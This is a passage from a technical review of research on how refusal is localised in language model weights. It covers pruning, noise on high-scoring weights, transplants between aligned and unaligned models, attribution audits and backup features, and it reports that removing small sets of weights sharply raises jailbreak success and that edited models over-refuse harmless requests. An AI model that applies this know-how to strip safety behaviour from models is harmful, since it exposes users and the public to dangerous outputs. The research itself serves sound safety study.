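Far more of the model contains information about harm than these removals touched. The team trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in the smaller model. More than half of these classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged refusal less than removing the selected weights did, for the same loss of ability. The effect of this information on the answer seems to depend on a smaller set of weights.

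### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation for why so little damage is enough to break refusal. A model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge and reasoning to do so. Safety training therefore only has to teach it whether to fulfil or refuse, along with a few standard ways of refusing. Li and Kim compare this to a yes-or-no classification task, which should need only a small part of the network.

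To test this, they sorted a model's units into four kinds. A unit is a whole neuron or channel with all its weights, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Wei and colleagues. Safety-critical units matter only for safety, utility-critical units only for general ability, complex units for both, and redundant units for neither. They sorted the units by how much each one's activation varies across refusals and across ordinary text, and by the size of its outgoing weights, without using gradients.

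Li and Kim removed three of the four kinds in turn. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Units removed | Share of all units | Average accuracy | Attack success without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.3% | 18% |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |

The safety-critical units matter for refusal, but the model can still refuse without them. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), removing them raised attack success only from 3% to 19%. Refusal was more fragile in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where removing 1.4% of the units raised attack success from 2% to 80% even with a system prompt, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.6%.

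Li and Kim classify the remaining 71% of units in the Llama-2 model as complex, meaning that they serve both safety and general ability. They classified these units by elimination and did not remove them in this test. By their account, most of the model contributes to safety, but only a small part is devoted exclusively to it. They write that safety relies on the critical units but is not constructed from them.

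The result is consistent with the hypothesis, but refusal could depend on a small set of units for other reasons. Li and Kim also compared the pretrained Llama-2 with its chat version and found that most of the safety-critical units had previously served general ability. This suggests that refusal reuses existing units, but not that training picked out a special kind of unit, since most units in the model had also previously served general ability.

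Researchers can also test whether refusal depends only on a particular region by freezing that region while they train the rest of the model on something else. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-2 model on 50 ordinary examples, and attacks succeeded 91% of the time whether they froze none of the weights or the 48% that scored highest for safety. Freezing helped more when Li and Kim fine-tuned models on a general instruction dataset. When they froze the safety-critical units and the top 6% of complex units, the share of test requests that got highly harmful answers fell from 18.8% to 10.6% for Llama-2 and from 37.2% to 28.2% for Llama-3. Changes elsewhere in the model still caused much of the loss of refusal.

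Other estimates count attention heads or neurons. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other work that attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons. A percentage of weights, a percentage of neurons and a number of heads can all describe the same mechanism.

### Noise on the highest-scoring weights

Qi and colleagues ran the broadest test of a gradient score, using their own Expected Safety Impact. They added random noise to the top-scoring 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% or 5% of all the model's weights, rather than deleting them. If high scores mark weights that matter for safety, adding noise to those weights should do more harm than adding the same noise to others.

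They tested eight models, from 8 to 235 billion parameters. Five are dense, meaning every token uses all the weights in each layer, and three are mixtures of experts. One of the dense models, Qwen2.5-14B-base, had no explicit safety training. For comparison, they added noise to randomly chosen weights and to the weights ranked highest by four other scores: gradient magnitude, SNIP, Wanda and a measure of how much switching off a neuron changes the model's activations.

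They computed the scores on requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. They then tested the noisy models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and on requests from WildJailbreak, which hide a harmful aim in a convoluted story or instruction. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack.

With noise on 1% of the weights, the attack success rates on HarmBench were:

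| Model | No noise | Random weights | Best rival score | Expected Safety Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-it | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama3-70B-it | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-it | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-it | 19.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-base | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-it (experts) | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
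| Qwen3-30B-A3B-it (experts) | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-it (experts) | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

The random control shows that adding noise to just any weights does not break refusal. On Llama3-8B-it, noise on a random 5% of the weights raised attack success by only 1.2 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, noise on the 1% of weights selected by the method's score raised the same model's attack success from 30.5% to 67.5%. Attack success reached 50.5% when the best rival score selected the weights and 31.6% when they were selected at random.

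On Llama3-8B-it, adding noise to the top 0.1% of weights, about eight million, raised attack success on HarmBench to 42.4%. Adding noise to the top 5% raised it to 62.0%. More than half of that total increase came from the top 0.1%.

Qi and colleagues reported general ability only for a separate training method based on the same scores, not for the noisy models. The strict grading offers some reassurance that the noise did not badly damage the models, since a badly damaged model would struggle to produce a complete harmful answer. But a model could lose much of its skill at arithmetic or coding and still comply with many of the test requests. The test therefore shows that the weights matter for safe behaviour, but not how much they matter for other abilities.

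Qi and colleagues also do not report the size of the noise, which affects how fair the comparison is. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, so adding noise tests it on a change it was not designed to predict. If the noise was proportional to the spread of the weights in each part of the model, the test would also closely match the assumption built into Expected Safety Impact. The large gaps between scores are convincing for this kind of damage, but the ranking could change under another kind.

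The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because attack success rises every time in the table. Noise normally averages zero, so it is as likely to push a weight towards refusal as away from it. To first order, attack success should therefore fall about as often as it rises.

For well-trained models, flattening probably explains this. In the toy model with w₁ = 3, the probability of refusing a harmful request is 0.993. Raising w₁ by 2 takes it almost to 1, while lowering w₁ by 2 takes it to 0.731, so the average of the two is 0.865. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can get much worse but hardly any better. The explanation works less well for Qwen2.5-14B-base, which already complied fully with 55.1% of the requests, so its compliance rate could have risen or fallen. Because that model had no explicit safety training, the score must also identify weights that matter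 for safe answers for reasons other than such training.

### Where the high scores are

Qi and colleagues then added up the scores within each layer and each type of matrix. In dense models, the highest totals were mostly in the middle layers, in the value matrices of the attention blocks and in the MLP blocks. In mixtures of experts, they were in the late layers, mainly in the MLP experts.

An attention block has four main matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the block draws on, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. High scores in the value matrices therefore suggest that refusal is sensitive to what information moves between positions, perhaps including whether the request is harmful. Qi and colleagues did not test what information these matrices carry.

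The totals depend on the number of weights as well as their scores. In Llama-3-8B, a value matrix has about 4 million weights and an MLP block about 176 million, so a high total for the value matrices is striking. A high total for the experts is less surprising, because they contain most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model. The shift towards late layers is harder to explain by the number of weights, since the layers within each model are about the same size.

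### Transplanting weights into an unaligned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which parts of a model make it refuse by copying parts of it into a closely related model that does not refuse, rather than by damaging the original. This requires two models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without.

They used two such pairs. In the first, the aligned model was RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second pair was based on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, so copying every weight should restore nearly all the refusals. They chose harmless requests in a similar way and checked all the answers by hand.

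On the larger set of requests, the first pair gave these results:

| Weights copied from the aligned model | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP blocks | 61 | 33 |
| All attention blocks | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
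| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |

The MLP blocks transferred far more refusal than the attention blocks. This held for both pairs on three smaller sets of 30 requests, with a ratio of at least 2.7 in every comparison. The MLP blocks also transferred over-refusal, at least in the first pair, so useful and mistaken refusals seem to depend on many of the same weights.

But the MLP blocks in the first pair also have about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, and Zong and colleagues do not adjust for this. The ratio of refusals, 61 to 8, is similar to the ratio of weights, so the result shows that the MLP blocks matter more in total but not that each of their weights matters more.

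Attention also contributes more to refusal than the figure of 8 suggests. The aligned model refused all 100 requests, but the two transplants together account for at most 69, so for at least 31 requests neither set of weights was enough on its own. Most of those refusals presumably need both sets, though Zong and colleagues did not copy the model's few other parameters separately.

Next, they divided the MLP blocks into groups of four layers. In the first pair, layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) were the most effective single group, with 13 refusals out of 100. Layers 20 to 23 came second with 11, and the other groups had between 4 and 8. In each of six searches that added the most helpful group at every step, layers 8 to 11 were added first.

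This result is less decisive than it sounds. In one of the six searches, every group produced zero refusals on its own, and in another, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other groups at three refusals out of 30. A secondary count of safe answers that weren't refusals broke both ties. The searches do support layers 8 to 11, but the effect is modest, and both pairs are of similar size.

The effects of the groups do not simply add up. Layers 16 to 19 produced at most 7 refusals by themselves, but adding them to layers 8 to 11 raised the total from 13 to 29. Six groups together produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh, the first four layers of the model, lowered this to 61. That drop could be due to chance, since the models sampled their answers at random. However, refusals also fell at some point in five of the six searches, once from 8 to 4 out of 30.

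These interactions make it hard to tie refusal to a single location. The most effective group of four is in the first half of the model, but the second half as a whole transferred nearly twice as many refusals as the first half.

### How both locations can be right

The two studies' results partly agree, since Qi and colleagues also found high scores in the MLP blocks of dense models. The results for attention seem to conflict. Value matrices score highly on Expected Safety Impact, but copying all the attention weights, including the value matrices, transferred little refusal.

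Both results can be right because Expected Safety Impact measures sensitivity in the finished model, while a transplant tests whether the copied weights are enough to make an otherwise unaligned model refuse.

Similarly, in the toy model with the pretrained weight u, refusal is equally sensitive to u and w₁ after safety training, but the training changed only w₁. Copying w₁ into the unaligned model therefore raises the probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.269 to 0.731, while copying u has no effect.

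Like u, real value matrices may carry information that the model already needed before safety training, and the MLP blocks may have learned to turn that information into a refusal. Nobody has shown this for the models in these studies. One could test it by measuring how much safety training changed the value matrices and then disturbing the same matrices in the aligned model.

With a small change, the toy model also shows that the effect of two weights together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose safety training raised both u and w₁ from 0.2 to 1. Before training, the refusal probability on a harmful request is 0.285. Copying either trained weight alone into the untrained model raises it to 0.354, but copying both raises it to 0.731. Each weight adds about 7 percentage points on its own, and the two together add 45, because the model multiplies them. In a model like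 this, testing parts one at a time would make each look unimportant.

### The training method changes the pattern

The location of refusal also depends on how developers trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods on each of the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning before each answer about whether the request was safe, and the third was ORPO, a form of preference training.

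These results come from swapping activations between prompts, so they concern activations, not weights. Components with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect suppress it.

The same model can have a concentrated or a diffuse pattern of refusal, depending on its training. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning, a single attention head had the largest effect (−0.33), which was to suppress refusal. The same head had a weaker effect after training with reasoning (−0.20) and after ORPO (−0.15). After training with reasoning, one late MLP block was dominant instead, with an effect of +0.90. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLP blocks.

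The other models did not follow the same progression. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO both produced fairly even effects, between +0.24 and +0.47 for every component tested, while training with reasoning produced uneven effects dominated by MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated after all three methods. No method consistently spread refusal across components, and how widely it spread also depended on the starting model.

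Even for one trained model, how distributed refusal appears can depend on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues also tracked how strongly activations on harmful and harmless prompts differed at each layer. In Llama and Qwen, the difference grew gradually after training with reasoning and never peaked sharply, which they interpret as a more distributed form of refusal. Yet in this version of Llama, a single MLP block had an effect of +0.90. The difference can build up over many layers while one late block still has a large effect on the model's answer.

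Some of the rankings are unstable. When the team resampled the prompts, the rank correlation for Gemma was 0.93 after training with reasoning but only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. This instability is partly expected when refusal is spread evenly across components, since small changes in the data easily reorder components with similar effects. A list of the "top" components is therefore not very informative for such a model.

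The largest effects in all three models were in late layers, later than the layers that stood out in the transplants. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues found the late peaks by exchanging the entire residual stream at one layer. Near the end of the model, the stream contains the results of nearly all the earlier computation, so exchanging it there can have a large effect no matter which layers computed the refusal.

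## Does a high score mean that a parameter causes refusal?

A high score is a reason to suspect a parameter, but it can mislead in both directions. A parameter can score highly and be dispensable, or score zero and be part of the reason the model refuses. A model with only two parts shows how. Suppose the strength of its refusal, r, is the sum of two contributions, a and b, up to a ceiling of 1:

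r = min(1, a + b)

With a = b = 1, the sum is 2, which is above the ceiling, so r = 1. A small change in either a or b leaves the sum above the ceiling and r unchanged, so both gradients are zero. Removing either one also leaves r at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Gradients and experiments that remove one input at a time therefore both make a and b look irrelevant, even though removing both reduces r to zero and ends refusal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar example to criticize both methods.

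The example combines saturation and redundancy, which can also occur separately. With a = 2 and b = 0 there is only saturation, as in the flat function that motivated integrated gradients. The gradient is zero, but removing a changes the output.

To isolate redundancy, let refusal r be the larger of a and b, with a = 1 and b = 0.9. The slope of r with respect to a is 1, so slope times value predicts that removing a will end refusal. But r only falls to 0.9, because b is then the larger value, so a scores high even though the model can easily do without it.

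Both errors arise because a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. It doesn't show what happens once r drops below the ceiling, or which part would take over.

Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from zero, help with saturation. In the original example, they give a and b a score of 0.5 each, which correctly adds up to 1. These scores divide the credit fairly, but they don't predict the effect of removing just one of the two. Removing a alone changes r by 0, not 0.5.

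Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does worse here, although it usually passes relevance through flat functions. A network would typically compute r as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). At a = b = 1 the max term is zero, so LRP passes no relevance back through it to a and b.

Sarpong and Commey object more broadly that all gradient-based attributions are associational, and become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state. Their survey is about inputs, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, where the causal question is often about the world outside the model. Causal claims about weights are easier to test, because anyone with a copy of the model can change a weight and run the model again. A parameter's gradient is a causal effect, but only of a tiny change to that parameter. Experiments can test whether the ranking of parameters also holds for large changes.

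### Sanity checks for image models

Researchers studying image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier, when they often judged saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest scores, by whether the maps looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two better tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer, and recomputed the map. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normal network. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

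Maps of plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

For integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values still traced the object's outline. This happens because each score is multiplied by the pixel's own value. SNIP multiplies by the weight instead and also takes the absolute value, so large weights could dominate its ranking in the same way.

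Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a score is accurate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Even if a score changes with the trained weights, it can still rank them badly. Nobody knows the correct map for an image, but researchers can at least test parameter scores by removing the high-scoring parameters and seeing what happens.

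### Sufficiency, specificity and necessity

Such experiments can support different claims, which papers on refusal do not always distinguish. An intervention is sufficient for an effect if it produces that effect. It is specific if similar interventions on other parameters do not produce the effect. A set of parameters is necessary for refusal if the model stops refusing without it. In the example with the ceiling, a and b are each sufficient for refusal, so neither is necessary, but the model needs at least one of them.

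In most of the experiments in the previous section, refusal failed when researchers damaged certain parameters, so these experiments tested whether the parameters were necessary for refusal. The transplants tested whether they were sufficient. Whether parameters are necessary can also depend on the system prompt. In the Llama-2 model that Li and Kim studied, refusal depended on the safety-critical units when there was no system prompt, but mostly did not when there was one.

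### The causal audit

Eswar and colleagues tested importance scores by zeroing whole rows of weight matrices and measuring the effect without retraining. They compared seven ways of choosing the rows. Three use attribution: LRP, integrated gradients, and a consensus that averages the two rankings. The other four use the sum of each row's Wanda scores, the average size of its output (mean activation), the average size of its weights, and random choice.

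The first part of the audit was about general language ability, in five base models. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues measured harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts text. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6. After they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of its rows, the results were:

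| Ranking | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Random | – | 762,286 |
| Weight size | – | 1,050,000 |

Any perplexity in the hundreds of thousands means the model is destroyed, so the order of the last four is uninformative. Even the consensus ranking did serious damage, lowering average accuracy on eight standard tests from 0.671 to 0.392. But the gap between the attribution methods and the rest is very large, and it appeared in all five models.

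The correlations show that a stable ranking can still be wrong. Wanda and mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 texts as from 128, but the model could not work without the rows they ranked as unimportant. Researchers often treat stability as a sign of reliability because it is easy to check.

Wanda is designed to compare weights within a row. This test compared entire rows across the whole model, so the result is weaker evidence against Wanda than it appears.

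### Making models refuse more

In the second part of the audit, on refusal, Eswar and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models, three from the LLaMA family and Qwen3-8B, and five categories of harmful request: hate, crime, adult, medical and legal. They ran LRP, integrated gradients and random choice on every model, and the consensus and mean activation only on LLaMA-3.1-8B. This gives 70 combinations of model, method and category.

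For the attribution methods, the team zeroed the rows with the highest contrastive scores, which push the model towards complying with harmful requests in particular. For each combination, they tried 36 settings of the penalty for ordinary text and the share of rows to zero. Among the settings where the model refused at most 10% of harmless requests and its perplexity was at most 100, they kept the one with the most refusals of harmful requests. One combination needed a looser limit on harmless refusals. They chose the settings by refusal rates on the test requests, so the reported rates are probably somewhat high.

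Before any change, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of the hate requests and 2.4% of the legal ones. When the rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus were set to zero, it refused between 82% and 95% of hate and crime requests and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. When random rows were set to zero instead, it refused 38% of hate requests and 30% of crime requests.

Mean activation produced one of the most stable rankings in the audit, but zeroing the rows it selected had the opposite effect, lowering refusal of hate requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. This method gave a strong contrastive score to at most 0.01% of rows, compared with 1.9% to 8.5% for LRP and integrated gradients. Eswar and colleagues attribute the drop in refusal to the method picking rows that are generally active, some of which support refusal.

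The attribution methods might have succeeded just by choosing the right layers. To check, the team built control sets for LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B that zeroed the same number of rows in every layer but chose the rows at random. The table gives the average refusal rate of three control sets for each category:

| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Gain |
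|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.662 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.765 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

The gains of 0.46 to 0.77 are good evidence that the choice of rows matters, not only the choice of layers. The evidence is strongest for hate, crime and adult requests. It is weaker for medical and legal requests because the controls there zeroed a random 10% of rows, which raised the base model's perplexity above 20,000 in the first part of the audit. A model that damaged would produce gibberish, which doesn't count as refusal, so a refusal rate near zero is a very weak baseline.

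### What the extra refusals cost

The edited models also refused many more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 such requests, the refusal rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The low refusal rates on the matched harmless requests understate this problem, because those requests are much easier to recognize as harmless.

The edits also made the model worse at arithmetic. It originally solved 51% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The edits for hate and crime lowered this by 22 to 34 percentage points, and after LRP edits for medical and legal requests, the model solved none. Much of this is probably general damage from deleting rows, since zeroing random rows for hate and crime lowered the score even more, by 43 to 50 points.

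Eswar and colleagues also tested the edited models on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Refusal reached 76% to 98% after the hate and crime edits, which they take as a sign that the models had learned more than refusal-like openings. But zeroing random rows also gave 78% for hate and 84% for crime, and the crime figure was higher than the one for integrated gradients. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether the chosen rows are special, and the layer-matched controls remain the better evidence.

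### The zeroed rows promoted compliance

The attribution methods zeroed only rows whose scores marked them as pushing towards compliance. Removing these rows leaves less to oppose the model's remaining tendency to refuse. The audit shows that removing them is sufficient to increase refusal, and that this effect is fairly specific to them. It does not show where refusal is stored in the model, and the team does not claim that the rows are necessary.

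In the toy model from earlier sections, setting w₂ to zero likewise makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, even though recognizing harm depends entirely on w₁. It also raises the probability of refusing a harmless request from 0.269 to 0.5, much as the real models began to refuse more requests that only sounded harmful.

Even for compliance, the methods differ in where they locate the top rows. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of the rows that LRP ranked highest for hate were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those that integrated gradients ranked highest were in the first third. Integrated gradients produced more refusal than LRP in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smallest LLaMA models, but on the two larger models each method produced more refusal in half of the comparisons.

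The results agree slightly more with earlier work about the type of matrix. Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP blocks, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the top rows by LRP were in the two input matrices of each MLP block. But a random choice would give about 67%, because those matrices contain two thirds of all the rows in the model.

### Choosing experts by gradient or by use

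*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) examines whether gradients identify influential parts of a model better than counting how often the model uses them. The study covers five mixture-of-experts models, each with between 256 and 6,144 experts in total. In each layer, a small component called a router chooses the experts for each token.

One ranking was based on how often the router sent tokens to each expert, and the other on the gradient of the loss with respect to that expert's router weights. For both, the team subtracted the average for 500 harmless prompts from the average for 500 harmful ones. They then disabled the top-ranked experts and counted how many of 100 other harmful prompts the model refused, labelling the answers by hand.

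Across five models and five set sizes, removing experts chosen by gradient reduced refusals more than removing those chosen by use in 24 of 25 comparisons. This was also true in 24 of 25 comparisons when the two sets handled about the same share of tokens instead of having the same number of experts. Experts chosen by gradient tended to be in deeper layers, so Siddiky and colleagues also compared sets with equal numbers of experts in every layer. Removing those chosen by gradient reduced refusals more in 23 cases and equally in two.

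The effect varied widely between models. At the setting that reduced refusals most in each model, they fell from 34 to 9 in OLMoE, from 82 to 59 in DeepSeek-MoE, from 94 to 74 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 94 to 82 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 58 to 49 in Mixtral. In OLMoE, removing experts chosen by use made the model refuse more often. In Mixtral, removing five experts had the largest effect, and removing more brought most of the refusals back.

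The 25 comparisons provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would, because each model's sets overlap and all were tested on the same 100 prompts. Some differences amount to only a few answers. But the consistency across five designs is hard to attribute to chance, and none of the answers was incoherent. Siddiky and colleagues did not measure the effect on general ability.

These gradients also come from a loss that measured how well the model predicted the text of the prompt, not a refusal or any other answer. A high score therefore means that an expert's selection matters for processing harmful text, and refusal may depend on that processing. The test supports using gradients as a guide to influence, but it cannot show that the chosen experts are specialized for refusal.

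### Two opposite targets with the same result

A gradient can also fail at the basic task of distinguishing "refuse more" from "refuse less". In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B, which they call the Reader, to describe in words what a change to its weights had taught it. They wrote two descriptions, one about learning to refuse unsafe requests and one about becoming more willing to comply with them. For each description, they computed the gradient of the Reader's loss, used it to choose rows, and zeroed those rows in the original Qwen3-14B.

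The original model refused 57.9% of 1,253 harmful prompts. With 0.5% of the rows zeroed, it refused 64.1% for the description about refusing and 55.4% for the one about complying. When Chen and colleagues computed the gradients on the original model instead of the Reader, the two descriptions no longer moved the refusal rate in the intended opposite directions.

A plausible reason is that the loss on a sentence about refusing mostly measures how well a model predicts that sentence. An ordinary model is not trained to connect such a sentence to its own behaviour, whereas the Reader's training provides some connection. Eswar and colleagues got useful gradients from ordinary models by differentiating the choice between refusing and complying on actual requests. So the failure seems to come from the quantity that Chen and colleagues differentiated, not from gradients as such.

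Even the Reader's success is modest. The rise of 6.2 percentage points is larger than would be expected by chance, but the fall of 2.5 points might not be. Refusals were counted by matching set phrases, and there is no data on how often the edited models refuse harmless requests, so the rise could include over-refusal.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling. From a pool of rows with large gradients, Chen and colleagues chose those with the most negative product of weight and gradient. To first order, zeroing such a row raises the loss on the description, so the edit should make the model fit the description less well. But refusal moved towards the description in both cases. Although the Reader's gradients contain some information about refusal, the usual first-order reasoning does not explain why these edits worked.

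### Is refusal redundant?

LRP and integrated gradients both made models refuse more, yet they selected almost entirely different rows. Of all the rows in the top 1% by either method, only 3% to 6% were in the top 1% by both, compared with about 0.5% for LRP and a random choice. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, in which many different sets of rows are sufficient. They connect this with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several independent directions in activation space can control refusal.

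"Redundant" can be misleading here, because different sets can have the same effect without either being a backup for the other. Three simple rules show this. In each one, a = b = 1 gives r = 1:

| Rule | Slope for a | r without a | r without b | r without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum: (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chain: a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

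One part can replace the other only in the first rule. In the sum and the chain, removing a has the same effect as removing b, so two methods could each find a different part and both appear to succeed. The same applies to compliance. Suppose the toy model had ten weights of −0.1 in place of w₂. Removing any five would raise the refusal probability from 0.731 to 0.818, and so would removing the other five. If many rows each contribute a little to compliance, we would expect the small overlap between LRP and integrated gradients.

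The evidence for real backups comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched for sets of features whose suppression made a model answer harmful prompts that it would normally refuse.

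Many of the features Prakash and colleagues found were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, 77 of 110 in LLaMA and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Refusal failed on fewer prompts when they left these features alone and suppressed only the active ones, even though suppressing an inactive feature should do nothing. The number of failures dropped from about 600 to 372 (of 861) in LLaMA and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to inactive features that switch on when the active ones are suppressed and keep the refusal going. In LLaMA, they found that 74% of the inactive features did switch on once the others were suppressed.

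The backup rule predicts this pattern, and it means that gradients can miss backup features. A feature that is inactive and stays inactive after a small change has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero, no matter how important it becomes once other features are removed.

It is less clear that these features are backups for refusal in particular. In LLaMA, about 97% of those that switched on did so at the marker that opens every text. Attention doesn't use later text, so the activations at that marker are the same for every prompt, and the features cannot be reacting to the request there. They may be responding to the disturbance itself, with refusal affected later. About 31% of them have descriptions related to punctuation or programming.

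Artificially activating the dormant features made Gemma call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it, which suggests a link to refusal. In LLaMA, the same intervention only produced answers that repeatedly used "no". Prakash and colleagues also warn that sparse autoencoders are unstable, since earlier work found that training runs shared only about 30% of their features.

The evidence for backups is stronger outside refusal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied how GPT-2-small, an early language model, completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the attention heads that normally supply the name roughly tripled the contribution of a group of backup heads, from 0.57 to 1.68. The model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Preventing the backup heads from responding removed this compensation, so its cause is clearly inside the model.

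*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair can come from counterweights, heads that already oppose the main ones in the undamaged model, rather than from a backup that switches on. When the main heads weaken, the counterweights oppose them less, so the output changes less than expected. The two explanations imply different gradients for refusal, because a counterweight is always active and can have a clear gradient, while a dormant backup has none.

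*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) searched four models for small sets of components that control refusal. Slightly different search settings gave different sets, but in one Mistral model two sets of ten components had nine in common. The paper describes the sets as a family of closely related mechanisms. The overlap in the audit was much smaller, at 3% to 6%, perhaps because the audit compared two different methods while these searches varied the settings of one.

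Strong redundancy is also hard to reconcile with how easily refusal breaks. Wei and colleagues ended most refusals by removing less than 3% of a model's weights. If every part had a good backup, that should not have been enough, unless the removed weights included the backups. A model may well have a few backups for some parts of the process and none for others, so that refusal survives the loss of one component but not of a well-chosen group.

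Removing sets of rows separately and then together would distinguish these possibilities. If two sets are backups for each other, removing both should have a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. If their contributions add, the joint effect should equal that sum. For the rows in the audit, this test would have to measure the margin between refusing and complying, because refusal rates already exceed 80% and cannot rise much further.

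## Do different sets of harmful requests pick out the same parameters?

Every importance score depends on the requests used to compute it. If refusal depended on one fixed group of parameters, requests about drugs and requests about cybercrime would pick out nearly the same group. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su, Benamara and Sun tested this by running published methods on many sets of harmful requests and comparing the resulting safety regions, the sets of parameters that a method ranks as most important for safe behaviour.

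The regions identified with different datasets overlapped only partly. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods cannot reliably find one. Their figures rule out a fixed region that every dataset would reveal, but the regions could still have many parameters in common.

### Three criteria for a safety region

Li, Su and colleagues propose three criteria for a meaningful safety region:

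- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- **Locality:** changing the region leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different safety datasets lead to the same region, even when each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

Earlier studies mostly tested the first two. Wei and colleagues, for example, sampled their requests several times but did not check whether the samples picked out the same weights.

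A region can meet the first two criteria and fail the third, since quite different sets of parameters can have the same effect on refusal. The third criterion matters to anyone who wants to protect a safety region during later training, because protecting the parameters found with one dataset may not be enough if another dataset would have picked out different ones.

### Ten datasets and five methods

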